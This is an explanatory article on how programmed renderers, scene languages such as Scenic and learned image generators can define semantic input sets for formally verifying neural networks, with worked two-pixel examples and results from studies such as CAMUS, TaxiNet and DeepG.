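# Programmed Renderers and Learned Image Generators as Sources of Input Sets for Neural Network Verification

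## What a verification input set is, and why images need a generator

Neural network verification means proving mathematically that a trained neural network behaves as required on every input in a specified set. A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, passes them through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear steps, and returns other numbers, such as a score for each kind of traffic sign. Training sets the weights from example data, so nobody writes the resulting rule or can check it by reading it. Engineers who want to use such networks in aircraft, cars or medical equipment therefore look for stronger guarantees than good results on test examples.

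A guarantee of this kind covers only one collection of inputs, called the input set. For some networks the set is easy to write. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report on a yearly contest between verification programs, includes a standard example, the ACAS Xu networks. These networks take five numbers that describe the state of aircraft and return a turn advisory, so a range for each number is a meaningful input set. Input sets for camera images are much harder to write, because an image has thousands of pixels and no range of pixel values picks out the images that show a runway from 200 metres away in light rain.

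Researchers get around this by describing the scene and letting a generator produce the images. Some use a programmed renderer, written from geometry and optics, and take as the input set every image it can draw from a range of scene parameters. Others use a learned generator, a model fitted to example images, and take every image it can produce from a range of its internal inputs. Scenes reconstructed from photographs combine the two, since the drawing procedure is fixed but the contents are learned. All of these give a semantic input set, which is described by factors such as camera position or weather.

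### The query and the pixel ball

A verification query is the question of whether a network's output f(x) satisfies a given property for every x in an input set X. In *When to Trust AI*, Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) split the query into a precondition on x and a postcondition that f(x) must meet whenever x meets the precondition. A verifier is a program that tries to answer the query. It can prove the property, return a counterexample (an x in X that violates the property), or stop without an answer. Kwiatkowska and Zhang call a verifier sound if the property holds whenever the verifier reports it as proved, and complete if the verifier also always reaches an answer and never reports a false violation.

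For images, the usual input set X is a small ball around one photograph x₀ with a known label. It contains every image made by changing each pixel of x₀ by at most ε, and the property to verify is that the network's label stays the same throughout. This choice comes from research on adversarial examples, in which an attacker changes an image almost invisibly and flips the network's answer. It requires no model of the world, and a person has to supply the correct label only once. It is still the norm for image classifiers in the competition that Ladner and colleagues describe. The newest such benchmark they describe uses ε between 1/255 and 8/255 of the brightness range, where 1/255 is a single step of ordinary digital colour.

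If a camera movement shifts a sharp edge between black and white by one pixel, the pixels along the edge change from one end of the brightness range to the other. A ball that contains the shifted image needs ε = 1, so it also contains every other possible image, including random noise. No useful classifier gives the same answer for all of them. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument: a large enough ball may contain the new views, but it drops the constraints that made them views of one scene, and the proof then fails for lack of precision.

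They worked directly with camera motion in flat scenes and tested the method on a classifier that decides whether a runway is visible. They certified it on 16% of test images for camera shifts of 10 cm and on 1% for rotations of 1°. The classifier may still be correct under these motions on the uncertified images, because the bounds also include some images that no camera motion produces. A certificate for small pixel changes would not have shown whether the classifier withstands camera motion at all.

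Weather is harder to specify because there is no formula to start from. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of one street sign under varying amounts of snow. Flakes cover parts of the sign and settle in different places, and Wu and colleagues point out that a simple analytical expression for that set of images would be hard to find.

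### Putting the generator inside the query

Let g be a generator, S the set of allowed parameter values, and g(s) the image that g produces from s. The input set is then every g(s) with s in S, and the query becomes:

for all s in S, Φ(s, f(g(s)))

where Φ is the property. The verifier now searches over s and treats g followed by f as one long function. This shrinks the search space a great deal. One competition benchmark joins an image generator to a second network and has five inputs in all, while a benchmark with ordinary pixel changes to full-size photographs has 150,528.

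The property in the query also refers to s, which matters at least as much. Suppose a car must detect every pedestrian. Stating this requirement for an arbitrary image x requires knowing whether x contains pedestrians and where they are, and a method that could determine this without error for any image would already be the perfect detector. With a generator, no such method is needed because s records where the pedestrians are. Similarly, a lane-keeping requirement can be that the network's estimate must lie within 20 cm of the lane offset in s.

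Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues (2020), in *CAMUS*, stated this query for driving simulators. Their argument was partly practical, since carmakers already used simulators to train and test their networks. They also proposed to split the driving network into a perception part p, which recovers the scene parameters from the image, and a reasoning part r, which picks an action from those parameters. The ideal requirement on perception is p(g(s)) = s for all s in S. A more realistic one allows a tolerance:

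for all s in S, ‖s − p(g(s))‖ ≤ ε

One then proves separately that r acts safely even when its input is off by up to ε. The proof about p can remain valid when traffic rules change, and r is easier to verify because it works on a short list of parameters.

Other work on vision-based control makes a similar split and runs into the problem that CAMUS addresses by adding a simulator. In *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) survey methods built on a "perception contract", a relation that the true state and the network's estimate of it must satisfy. They note that a network verifier cannot check such a contract, because it refers to the true state and the network receives only the image. Placing g in front of the network makes the true state an input of the query, so the contract can be checked, but the result then holds only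 for images that g produces.

Girard-Satabin and colleagues remark that the simulator need not give each parameter setting its own image, but the tolerance version can hold only if settings that share an image lie within 2ε of each other. When two settings s and s′ share an image, p returns the same answer for both, so its error on at least one of them is at least half the distance between s and s′. A pedestrian hidden behind a lorry violates the 2ε condition unless the property excludes hidden pedestrians.

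The experiment in the CAMUS paper is tiny. The "simulator" is a Python script that places white one-pixel obstacles on a square black image, 3, 5 or 7 pixels a side. The network has two hidden layers and should signal a change of direction whenever an obstacle is in the bottom half. The researchers translated the trained network into logical formulae and passed these to general-purpose solvers, programs that decide whether a set of constraints has any solution. The solvers searched for an image that has an obstacle in the bottom half but doesn't trigger the signal. If no such image exists, the network detects an obstacle in the bottom half whenever there is one.

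| Image side | Images the simulator can produce | Training + test images | z3 | CVC4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 pixels | 512 | 461 + 51 | 0.04 s | 0.08 s |
| 5 pixels | 2,672 | 500 + 500 | 30.2 s | 61.2 s |
| 7 pixels | 19,650 | 500 + 500 | 434 s | no answer in an hour |

Both solvers confirmed the property whenever they finished. Two others, Yices and COLIBRI, did not settle it at any of the three image sizes. The largest image has about five times as many pixels as the smallest, and z3 took about ten thousand times as long on it, though the network was also larger.

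More important for the idea itself, the solver was never given a generator. Girard-Satabin and colleagues constrained the pixels directly, with a handwritten line for each pixel that makes it 0 or 1. As they describe it, that constraint allows all 2⁴⁹ black-and-white 7×7 images, about 563 trillion, whereas they count only 19,650 simulator outputs, which is the number of images with at most three white pixels. The proof is therefore stronger than it had to be, which does no harm here. Had they wanted only the 19,650, running the network on each would have been quicker than using z3. Constraining the pixels directly in this way would not work for a realistic simulator, and they left the encoding of g to future work.

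### A camera with two pixels

A very small example illustrates such proofs. A camera has two pixels, and a spot of light slides from one to the other. The spot's position s runs from 0 to 1, and the image is (s, 1 − s). The network adds the two pixel values, x₁ and x₂, and the property is x₁ + x₂ > 0.9, meaning roughly "the light is on". The property holds for every s because the sum is always 1.

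A verifier that uses bound propagation works without that insight. It computes guaranteed lower and upper limits for each intermediate value, step by step, from the limits on the inputs. With s between 0 and 1, both pixels lie between 0 and 1, so the computed limits on their sum are 0 and 2. The lower limit is below 0.9, so the proof fails even though the property is true.

The two limits don't capture how the pixels are related. They describe the box [0,1]×[0,1], while the real images form a single diagonal line across it. The box is an over-approximation because it contains every real image as well as others, such as the all-black image (0, 0). That image violates the property, but no position of the light produces it, so it is a spurious counterexample. Over-approximation is still safe for proving properties, since any property that holds on the whole box also holds on the line. The box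 is also the smallest pixel ball that contains all the views, with centre (0.5, 0.5) and ε = 0.5, so this is a small instance of the camera-motion problem.

The proof succeeds if we split the range of s into enough equal pieces and treat each one separately. On the piece from a to a + w, the first pixel is at least a and the second is at least 1 − a − w, so their sum is at least 1 − w. The property requires a sum above 0.9. Ten pieces give a lower bound of exactly 0.9, which is not enough, but eleven give 10/11, about 0.909, which proves the property on every piece.

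A property with a smaller margin requires more pieces, and with a threshold of 0.99 the same method needs 101. The number of parameters matters even more. Eleven pieces along each of five parameters make 161,051 boxes, and partitioning is infeasible for thousands of independent pixels. Generated sets suit partitioning because they have few parameters.

With better bounds, a verifier needs fewer pieces. It can carry each value as a linear expression in s rather than as a pair of numbers. The pixels are then s and 1 − s, the s cancels in the sum, and the proof takes one step. The nonlinear part of a network prevents this from working exactly. That part is most often the ReLU, which passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. When the input h of a ReLU ranges from a negative limit l to a positive limit u, Kwiatkowska and Zhang give the standard replacement, which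 bounds the ReLU above by the line u(h − l)/(u − l) and below by a line αh, with α anywhere from 0 to 1.

Suppose the two-pixel network also applied a ReLU to x₁ − x₂. The ReLU's input is 2s − 1, which runs from −1 to 1, and its upper linear bound is s. At s = 0.5, the true output is 0 but the bound is 0.5. Splitting the range at s = 0.5 makes the bounds exact, because the output is always 0 on the lower half and 2s − 1 on the upper half. The strongest current tools use linear bounds and split wherever the bounds are too loose, a method called branch and bound. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track this way.

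The eleven pieces cover every position of the light, infinitely many of them, while eleven test images cover only eleven positions. If a faulty network fails only for s between 0.5001 and 0.5002, a thousand random tests miss the fault about 90% of the time. A sound verifier cannot report the property as proved, however narrow the fault is. Mitra and colleagues likewise note that simulation runs work on full-scale systems but give no guarantee, while formal verification gives the guarantee but has severe trouble with scale. Girard-Satabin and colleagues add that tests yield at best a statistical bound on failures.

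Both still depend on the choice of set. Suppose the real camera is dimmer than the model, and each pixel has only 80% of the brightness in the formula. The image is then (0.8s, 0.8 − 0.8s), its sum is 0.8, and the property fails at every position of the light. The proof is still correct, but it covered only the images (s, 1 − s) and the eleven boxes around them. No image in those boxes has a sum below 10/11, so the dim image was not in the set. A thousand simulated tests with the same formula would also have missed the problem.

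### How a generated set can be wrong

The dim camera is a case of real images missing from the set. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, measure such gaps by the distance from a real image to the closest image in the set. If the distance is below δ, the set meets what they call the necessary subset property, with error at most δ, for that image. By mean squared difference, one of the distances they suggest, the dim image is only 0.01 away from the set, because adding 0.1 to each pixel gives an image exactly on the line. The property being verified still fails on the dim image, so a small distance is reassuring only if the proof also covers everything within that distance. Such a proof would correctly have failed here. The other remedy is to make brightness a parameter of g, which works if someone thinks of brightness. Girard-Satabin and colleagues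 recall a fatal crash in which a car's camera did not distinguish a white truck from a bright sky, a combination that test designers would have been unlikely to think of.

A set can also include impossible images. Partitioning removes those that come from the verifier's over-approximation, like the all-black image above, but not those that the generator itself produces. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) count a generated test image as valid if a human expert can confidently give it a label from the task. A car is not a valid input for an animal classifier, even though the classifier will still label it as an animal. Across five generating tools and three tasks, 84% of the images passed automated validity checks. This figure doesn't estimate how much of any one generator's whole output is valid, because the tools were searching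 for images that a classifier gets wrong, and some changed pixels directly. A finished proof still holds if the set includes impossible images, but they can prevent a proof because the network must behave correctly on them too.

Wrong labels, where s records one thing and the image shows another, do more damage. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) shows a generated handwritten digit that should be a 9 but that people recognise as a digit other than 9. If such an image is in the set, a network can pass the query only by giving the wrong answer on it, so a correct network fails. Programmed renderers can also produce wrong labels. The pedestrian behind the lorry is in s but not visible in the image, so a property that requires braking for every pedestrian in s requires it on what looks like an empty road.

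Some of these errors are easier to notice than others. When a proof fails, the verifier can return a counterexample, which Wu and colleagues recommend examining to decide whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. A person who examines it will often recognise an impossible image or a wrong label immediately. An image missing from the set can never appear as a counterexample, because the verifier searches only the set. When a proof succeeds, there is no counterexample to examine.

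## How the set is written down in a scene program and in a learned model

A person has to read the description of the input set to notice that some kind of image is missing from it, and the two kinds of generator differ a lot in how much of that description a person can understand. A programmed renderer's description consists of scene parameters, their ranges, and the code that turns the parameters into an image. A learned generator's description consists of a file of trained weights and a region of latent values, which are network inputs that nobody assigned a meaning to.

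### From a scene to pixels

A programmed renderer starts from the shapes in a scene (usually meshes of small triangles), a material for each surface, the lights and a camera, and computes the image in stages.

Projection determines where each point lands in the image. For an ideal camera, a point X metres to the right, Y metres up and Z metres ahead lands at

(fX/Z, fY/Z)

where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 500, a patch of lane paint 1 m to the right and 10 m ahead lands 50 pixels to the right of the image centre. If the car drifts 20 cm to the left, the patch lands at 60 pixels. Paint 20 m ahead moves only from 25 to 30. A single number, the car's offset, moves the whole road in the image, and geometry fixes how far each point goes.

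Several surfaces may project onto the same pixel, so the renderer keeps the nearest opaque one. It then computes a colour. For a matte surface under one lamp, the usual rule is

a · L · max(0, cos θ)

where a is the fraction of light that the surface reflects, L is the brightness of the lamp, and θ is the angle between the direction of the light and the perpendicular to the surface. Light transport adds what this rule leaves out, mainly shadows and light that bounces off other surfaces. High-quality renderers estimate it by following many random light paths for each pixel, so two runs with different random numbers give slightly different images. Games mostly use faster approximations.

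The last step is a camera model, which applies blur, exposure and sensor noise and rounds each value to one of 256 levels. The dim camera in the two-pixel example was an error at this stage, with the wrong exposure applied to correct geometry.

### Ranges and scene programs

The simplest way to describe a set of scenes is a box, meaning a range for each named parameter. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, used something close to a box to test TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. TaxiNet uses a neural network to estimate the aircraft's position from a camera on the wing. They varied six parameters: the aircraft's starting distance from the centreline (up to 8 m either side), its starting distance along the runway (up to 2,000 m), its heading (within 30° of straight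 ahead), the time of day (6 am to 6 pm), the type of cloud (six options) and the amount of rain. Readers can see from this list that the set has no night scenes and only one runway, and can object to those limits.

The team wrote the ranges in Scenic, a programming language for describing scenes. As Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) explain in *Scenic*, the line `Car offset by (Range(-10, 10), Range(20, 40))` puts a car 20 to 40 m ahead of the camera and up to 10 m to either side. Defaults set everything else, such as the car's model and its heading along the road. Scenic also applies built-in rules, such as requiring that objects not overlap and that each be in the camera's view. Writers can add their own rules with a `require` statement. The set is then the box of values that the ranges allow, minus those that break a rule.

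A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes. The tool draws values at random and starts again if they break a rule. Finding a valid scene took at most several hundred attempts in the scenarios Fremont and colleagues tried. Random sampling suits testing, but a proof ignores the probabilities and has to cover every scene the program could produce, which can be far more than is apparent from its code.

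In one example, a car's braking strength has mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.02, cut off at 0.5 and 1. Nearly every test would use a value between 0.74 and 0.86, but a proof would have to cover everything from 0.5 to 1. The `mutate` statement is worse because it adds bell-curve noise, which has no outer limit, to an object's position. A proof about a car meant to be near one spot would then have to cover every position the rules allow. Scenic also has soft requirements, which remove nothing from the set because they need to hold only with a stated probability. Anyone reusing a test program as an input set should replace all of these with hard limits. Plain ranges carry over unchanged. The driving benchmark *ScenicRules* (2026) uses them for quantities such as target speed and braking force, so that one short program stands for many scenarios.

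Some parameters have no in-between values, so a proof has to treat each combination of them separately. Fremont and colleagues rendered the scenes for their driving experiments with the video game Grand Theft Auto V, which gave them 13 car models and 14 types of weather. A scene with two visible cars therefore has 13 × 13 × 14 = 2,366 cases, each with its own ranges for position and time of day.

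### Procedural generators and random seeds

A procedural generator also builds the objects. *Infinite Photorealistic Worlds using Procedural Generation* (Raistrick, Lipson and colleagues, 2023) describes *Infinigen*, a large procedural generator for natural landscapes. Infinigen first composes a layout with random camera positions, then builds the plants, animals and terrain, applies materials and renders the image. It consists of 182 smaller generators, each for one kind of thing, such as mountains or fish. Together they have about 1,070 parameters that a person can understand, such as the overall height of a mountain.

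The program also has many lower-level parameters, such as the height of every point on the mountain, which Raistrick and colleagues do not count. It fills these in at random, starting from a seed, a whole number that determines the entire sequence of random choices, so the same seed always gives the same mountain.

Seeds are convenient for testing but awkward for proof, because mountain 7 is not between mountains 6 and 8. A range of seeds is therefore only a list, which bound propagation cannot use. One could prove the property separately for each seed, but this would cover only those mountains. Or one could give every point on the mountain its own range of heights. This covers all the mountains, but it also covers jagged shapes that the random process would practically never produce. It also takes 10,000 parameters for a grid of 100 × 100 points, which removes much of the advantage of having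 few parameters.

### Sets of latent values

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder network, which compresses an image into a few latent values, and a decoder network, which reconstructs the image from them. It is trained to reconstruct images accurately and to keep the latent values close to a standard normal distribution. After training, the decoder alone can serve as the generator g, with latent values z drawn from that distribution. In a conditional VAE, the decoder also receives a label c, such as a distance, so the image is g(c, z).

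A generative adversarial network (GAN) has no encoder. Its generator turns random z into images, and a second network learns to distinguish them from real ones. The two networks are trained against each other. In a conditional GAN, both also receive c, so the second network can reject a realistic image that doesn't match its label. Researchers have used a generator of this kind in a proof about aircraft taxiing.

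A diffusion model uses a network trained to remove noise from images. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, often tens of times, while a text prompt or another condition guides the result. The latent values are the starting noise, which has as many values as the image or a compressed version of it. A compressed version with 64 × 64 positions and four numbers at each has 16,384 latent values. Some procedures also add fresh noise at every step, and that noise is part of the input too.

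For any of these models, the input set is every image that g produces from some region of z. The obvious region is a box, though it fits a standard normal distribution badly. If each latent value is limited to between −2 and 2, the box contains about 69% of random draws with 8 latent values and about 1% with 100. The decoder has also had very little training near the box's corners, since even with 8 latent values only about one draw in 10,000 lies as far from the centre as a corner does. A line is a much smaller region, made up of a starting point and every point up to some distance from it in one direction. A polytope, a solid with flat faces, can follow a cluster of latent values more closely than a box.

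### Whether parameters have a meaning and a unit

A learned generator can have meaningful inputs if its training images come with labels. Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, trained a decoder whose two inputs are a car's distance from a lane marking in metres and its angle to the marking. They collected 10,000 labelled images from a driving simulator and reduced each to 16 × 16 pixels. Then they joined the decoder to a second network, which estimates the distance using the decoder's image, and tried to prove that the estimate is always within 25 cm of the distance given to the decoder.

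A grid divided the two ranges into 400 cells. The solver proved the property on 218 cells (55%), found counterexamples in 56 and reached no answer on 126. The run took about 208 hours. Each counterexample is a distance and an angle, so it is as readable as one from a programmed renderer, and an engineer can use it without looking at the picture.

Serrano and colleagues then added a latent value, z. They put a diagonal break of varying width in the lane marking in about half of the training images and let a conditional VAE learn how to represent the break. One of the ranges in this second experiment is z from −0.1 to 0.1. This range has no unit, so one has to decode some images and measure them to find out how wide a break it allows.

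In *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, Yuan, Wang and Su (2023) present GCert, a method that looks for useful directions in the latent space of an existing generator, such as a direction that opens the eyes in a portrait. They found around 35 directions for a set of high-resolution portraits. GCert returns each direction as a list of numbers, and a person names it after looking at what changes in the image.

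A simulator parameter does not always have the effect its name suggests. TaxiNet's rain parameter is a percentage, but Fremont and colleagues noticed that X-Plane, their flight simulator, seemed to show no rain below about 25%, so they restricted rainy scenes to 25% and above. Without that observation, a range of 0 to 20% could have been mistaken for a set of images in light rain when it contained only dry ones.

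### Whether one can list what is missing

A programmed set excludes everything outside its parameter ranges and everything for which the program has no parameter or object. Some of these exclusions are documented. The taxiing study, for example, originally had parameters for a tyre mark on the runway, but the team removed them after finding that the mark had a negligible effect on the network. Nobody can list everything that a simulator lacks, but a reader can check whether the program can draw a particular hazard, such as a fallen branch.

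With a learned generator, the same check is much less conclusive. If fallen branches never appeared in the training images, the generator probably cannot produce them. Yuan and colleagues say that their method cannot certify changes absent from the generator's training data, and suggest further training on the missing kind of image. But even a generator trained on images of fallen branches may never produce them, or may do so only at latent values outside the chosen region.

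The exclusions can also be systematic but hard to describe. Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, use a VAE with 8 latent values, trained on greyscale road images from a simulator. They group the images by steering action, such as all those that call for a steering value between 0.1 and 0.4. For each group, they take latent samples within two standard deviations of the group's mean, build the smallest polytope that contains them, and enlarge it slightly in every direction. The two-standard-deviation limit deliberately leaves out the least typical images of the group. These could be images of the sharpest bends or of worn paint, but it isn't possible to tell which from the eight latent values.

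### Whether the correct label comes with the image

A programmed renderer computes the image and the label from the same scene. Raistrick and colleagues obtain the distance to every visible surface and each object's outline and bounding box directly from the shapes they render. They avoid a common graphics shortcut that makes a flat surface look rough, because the stored shape would then not match the image.

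The label can still be wrong for the purpose, as with the pedestrian behind the lorry. Fremont and colleagues explain Scenic's `can see` test, which is related to its visibility rule, as a check on whether an object lies inside a cone of view. The hidden pedestrian passes this check, so someone has to add another for objects that block the view.

In Serrano and colleagues' experiment, each image is labeled with the position they requested from the decoder, but the decoder may draw the marking somewhere else. If it receives 1 m and draws the marking at 1.2 m, an estimator that reads the image perfectly will be 20 cm off the label, which is most of its 25 cm tolerance. Their measure of similarity between original and redrawn images averaged 0.823, where 1 is a perfect match. The proof depends on how far a marking can be out of place, which this score doesn't measure.

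Parameshwaran and Wang's polytope method makes the stronger assumption that every point in a polytope decodes to an image for which the group's steering action is correct. They argue that this holds because the corner points all belong to the group and every other point is a mixture of them, but a mixture of group members need not belong to the group. For example, if the right-hand bends form a crescent in latent space with straight roads in the hollow, the polytope fills the hollow and so contains straight roads labelled as right-hand bends.

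A second problem with their groups is that the formula defining a group uses the output of the network under test, even though they record the steering of the simulator's autopilot with each image. If they built the groups that way, the labels were the network's own outputs, including its mistakes.

With ordinary images, the verifier proved all five requirements for both networks in less than a second each. With brightness varying from 50% to 150%, the larger network failed two of the five. Checks on ranges of pixel values took about 3 to 5 seconds. The results establish that the network's steering stays within the stated range throughout the polytope. Whether that steering is correct depends on the assumption about labels.

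GCert makes a weaker assumption about labels. It starts from an image with a known label and checks that the network's prediction stays the same along a line, assuming only that no image on the line shows something else.

### Whether one factor can change alone

In the taxiing study, Fremont and colleagues ran more than 4,000 simulations with random values from their six ranges. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 m of the centreline in 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. It did so in only 55.2% of the runs, and it left the runway in 9.1%. This was testing rather than proof, but a proof would use the same kind of scene set.

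They then plotted performance against each parameter. The system did badly in the early morning, when the light was dim. It also veered off between 1,350 and 1,500 m along the runway, where the airport map showed another runway crossing, which interrupted the painted lines. Under a clear sky, the system worked well at noon but badly at 2 or 3 pm, which was puzzling at first because the runway was still bright. It did better at those times under heavy cloud.

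The researchers noticed in the images that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. They repeated the clear-sky runs at different times of day with only the simulator's shadows switched off, and the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. They also gave the steering controller the true position instead of the network's estimate. Every failure they had found went away, so the fault lay in the network, not the controller. New training images from the same ranges raised the success rate to 82%, and extra images from the start of the runway and around the crossing raised it to 86%.

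The shadow resulted from the time and the cloud and was not itself one of the six parameters. The team could isolate it because the renderer has a separate switch for shadows. A learned generator may have no such switch. When Yuan and colleagues moved through the latent space of BigGAN, a GAN, a dog's orientation and posture changed together, sometimes abruptly. They therefore set two conditions, independence and continuity. Independence means that a move in one direction changes only one aspect of the image. Continuity means that the aspect changes gradually, so that the line between an upright digit and the same digit turned by 30° contains all the smaller rotations and nothing else.

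To find independent directions, they use the matrix J, which records how fast each pixel changes with each latent value. A small move Δz changes the image by approximately J·Δz. They remove what they treat as noise from JᵀJ and use the result to compute perpendicular directions v₁, v₂ and so on. The resulting image changes, Jv₁ and Jv₂, are also approximately perpendicular, but this applies only to pixel changes near one starting point. If the dogs in the training images usually turn their heads when they lie down, a single direction can still contain both changes. A direction that changes only one feature near the starting point may also change others further along the line.

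For continuity, the generator is retrained with an additional penalty that pulls each image on a line towards the images at the line's ends, more strongly towards the nearer one. The penalty alone could not produce a rotation, because blending two photographs gives a double exposure. The original training objective still applies and has to keep the images realistic.

For geometric changes, they drew a rectangle around each object and checked its position, angle and size at thousands of intermediate points. Every check passed, but the rectangles could not separate shearing from rotation or scaling. Changes of weather, style or facial expression have no such ground truth, so for those they relied on inspecting examples.

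Serrano and colleagues had the same problem with the break in the lane marking. They had to limit the encoder's capacity so that changing z would change only the break. An encoder with more capacity can also store the car's position in z, so changing z also moves the marking. With the restricted encoder and a looser tolerance of 50 cm, the solver proved 37% of 242 cells.

### What nobody can read in a renderer

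A scene program may fit on one page, but it relies on much more code. Infinigen has 40,485 lines and runs on top of Blender, the graphics software that does the drawing. The code for both is open. Grand Theft Auto V's code is closed, so Fremont and colleagues had to place their cars with a plugin that calls the game's internal functions. They could set a car's colour, but its shape was fixed. Readers of their ranges have to trust engine code they cannot inspect.

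A Scenic program also describes scenes, not images. Fremont and colleagues ran the same program in two driving simulators, CARLA and LGSVL, and got different images. A program therefore defines an input set for an image network only together with one version of one simulator and its files.

Many of those files are data, such as car models made by hand or scanned, and textures photographed or painted. Raistrick and colleagues compare Infinigen with 23 other synthetic datasets and generators, and list an outside source of objects for 22 of them, such as a video game, a commercial library or a collection of scans. If every pedestrian in the library wears trousers, no clothing parameter will show this, and one has to look through the models to find out. This is like looking through a learned generator's training images, but easier, because the renderer can certainly use whatever is in the library.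 Scenes reconstructed from photographs rely most on data, since their entire contents are fitted.

### When a language model writes the scene program

In 2025 and 2026, several groups had language models write the scene description from ordinary text. Although a learned model writes it, the description is still a program that a person can read before anyone relies on it. *David vs. Goliath* (Bauerfeind, Salarpour and colleagues, 2025) compares how well 13 models write Scenic programs. One short program in the paper places a Toyota 7 to 12 m ahead of a Volkswagen and up to 5 m to either side, at noon under a clear sky. A reader could find a mistake in any of those values in about a minute.

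Reading the program is necessary because it can run and still be wrong. Bauerfeind and colleagues cite an earlier system in which 99.9% of the programs compiled, meaning that Scenic accepted them as well formed. Only 58.7% of those produced a valid simulation, and even a valid simulation may not match the request. Bauerfeind and colleagues asked 11 specialists to rate the quality of programs.

Omissions in a description are harder to catch than errors. *Chat2Scenic* (Gao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) generates programs for 123 scenarios, most of them from crash studies and vehicle regulations, and 76.42% of the programs compile. When the description doesn't state the weather, map or car clearly enough, the system silently inserts a default, which for weather is a clear noon. This is harmless in a test, but in an input set it means that a requirement that doesn't mention weather, which a regulator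 may have intended for all weather, is proved only for a clear noon. The default at least appears as a line in the program. A text-to-image model given the same description would also have to fill in some weather, but there would be no line to check.

Other systems have the model write conditions instead of procedures. In *Traffic Scenario Orchestration from Language via Constraint Satisfaction* (2026), a language model turns a description into formal constraints, and a solver finds scenes that satisfy them rather than drawing scenes at random and discarding those that don't. This form is closer to what a verifier needs because the constraints define the set.

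The most ambitious work, *InfiniDream* (Huang, Chien and colleagues, 2026), changes the generator itself by having a model edit Infinigen's code to create kinds of object that Infinigen lacked. The model may rewrite the modules for one kind of object, but it normally can't change the shared low-level code. It must adjust the ranges of the random choices rather than fix those choices to match a reference picture, so the result is still a family of objects. Of 100 object programs, 98 ran.

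In Huang and colleagues' system, the model chooses from a fixed vocabulary, for instance that an object should float or stand upright, and ordinary code computes the coordinates. This way, 7.8% of the objects ended up out of view or too small to make out, compared with 50.9% when a model placed them itself. But if the code finds no position that meets all the conditions, it relaxes some of them, and the written plan no longer describes the scenes exactly. Anyone who wanted to use the plan as an input set would also have to read the rules for relaxing those conditions.

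## Proving properties through a programmed renderer

A scene program specifies the images a proof should cover, but a verifier cannot use it directly. Ordinary rendering code turns one exact scene into one image, whereas a verifier needs bounds on every pixel over a range of scenes. Researchers have therefore rewritten parts of the rendering process in forms that a verifier can bound. They started with changes to a single photograph and now handle three-dimensional scenes with tens of thousands of edges, though only with tiny images and very plain graphics.

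### Image changes as extra layers

Brightness is the easiest case. Adding s to every pixel of a photograph x gives x + s, and one network layer can compute this from s if its biases are the pixel values of x. Two ReLUs per pixel then keep the values between 0 and 1, as required, because ReLU(v) − ReLU(v − 1) is 0 when v is negative, v when v is between 0 and 1, and 1 above that. Placing these operations before the classifier gives a network whose only input is s, and an ordinary verifier can check it over a range of s.

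*Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (2019) presents Semantify-NN, a general version of this idea with layers for hue, saturation, lightness, brightness, contrast and rotation. A brightness layer can only lighten or darken the image as a whole, while a pixel ball also includes images in which some pixels are lighter and others darker.

Rotation is much harder. To compute a pixel of the rotated image, the program turns the pixel's coordinates back by the angle θ. They usually land between four pixels of the original, so the program averages those four values, weighting the closer ones more. Semantify-NN separately bounds each sine, cosine, absolute value and product in this calculation, and the bounds get looser with each operation. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) compensates for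 loose bounds with speed. Its verifier runs on graphics processors and is 60 to 42,600 times faster than earlier ones, fast enough to use during training.

DeepG, which Balunović and colleagues published in 2019, bounds the whole calculation as one function of the angle. For a lower bound on one pixel, it works in three steps:

1. It computes the pixel's value at a number of sampled angles and finds the straight line Aθ + B that stays below all the samples with the smallest average gap.
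2. It computes a Lipschitz constant L for the gap between the pixel's value and the line, which is a limit on how much the gap can change per degree.
3. It cuts the range of angles into pieces. Within a piece of width w, no angle is more than w/2 from the middle, so the gap is at least its value at the middle minus L·w/2. If the lowest of these numbers is negative, DeepG moves the line down by that amount.

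Suppose the range is 1° wide and split into fifty pieces, and L is 0.5 per degree. The allowance L·w/2 is then 0.005, slightly more than one step of ordinary digital colour. If the gap is not negative at the middle of any piece, lowering the line by 0.005 makes it a guaranteed lower bound. The same procedure gives an upper line. As *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) explains, a verifier such as DeepPoly needs linear constraints on the pixels, and DeepG supplies them.

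The bounds are tight, but computing them is slow. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, redesigned DeepG for graphics processors as Super-DeepG. They proved that the best line in step 1 always touches at least one sample, so the program can try each sample in turn instead of using an optimisation solver. They also replaced the gradual subdivision in step 3 with a fixed grid. For rotations of up to 10° either way on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, DeepG and Super-DeepG both certified 65% of the images. The network classified 74% correctly without rotation, so 65% is close to the maximum possible. The time per image fell from 2,390 seconds to 7.58, partly because DeepG ran on an ordinary processor.

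On the same network, the verifier from Yang and colleagues never certified more than 23%, even with pieces of 0.000002°. It matched Super-DeepG on a CIFAR-10 network trained specifically for it, where both certified about 63%.

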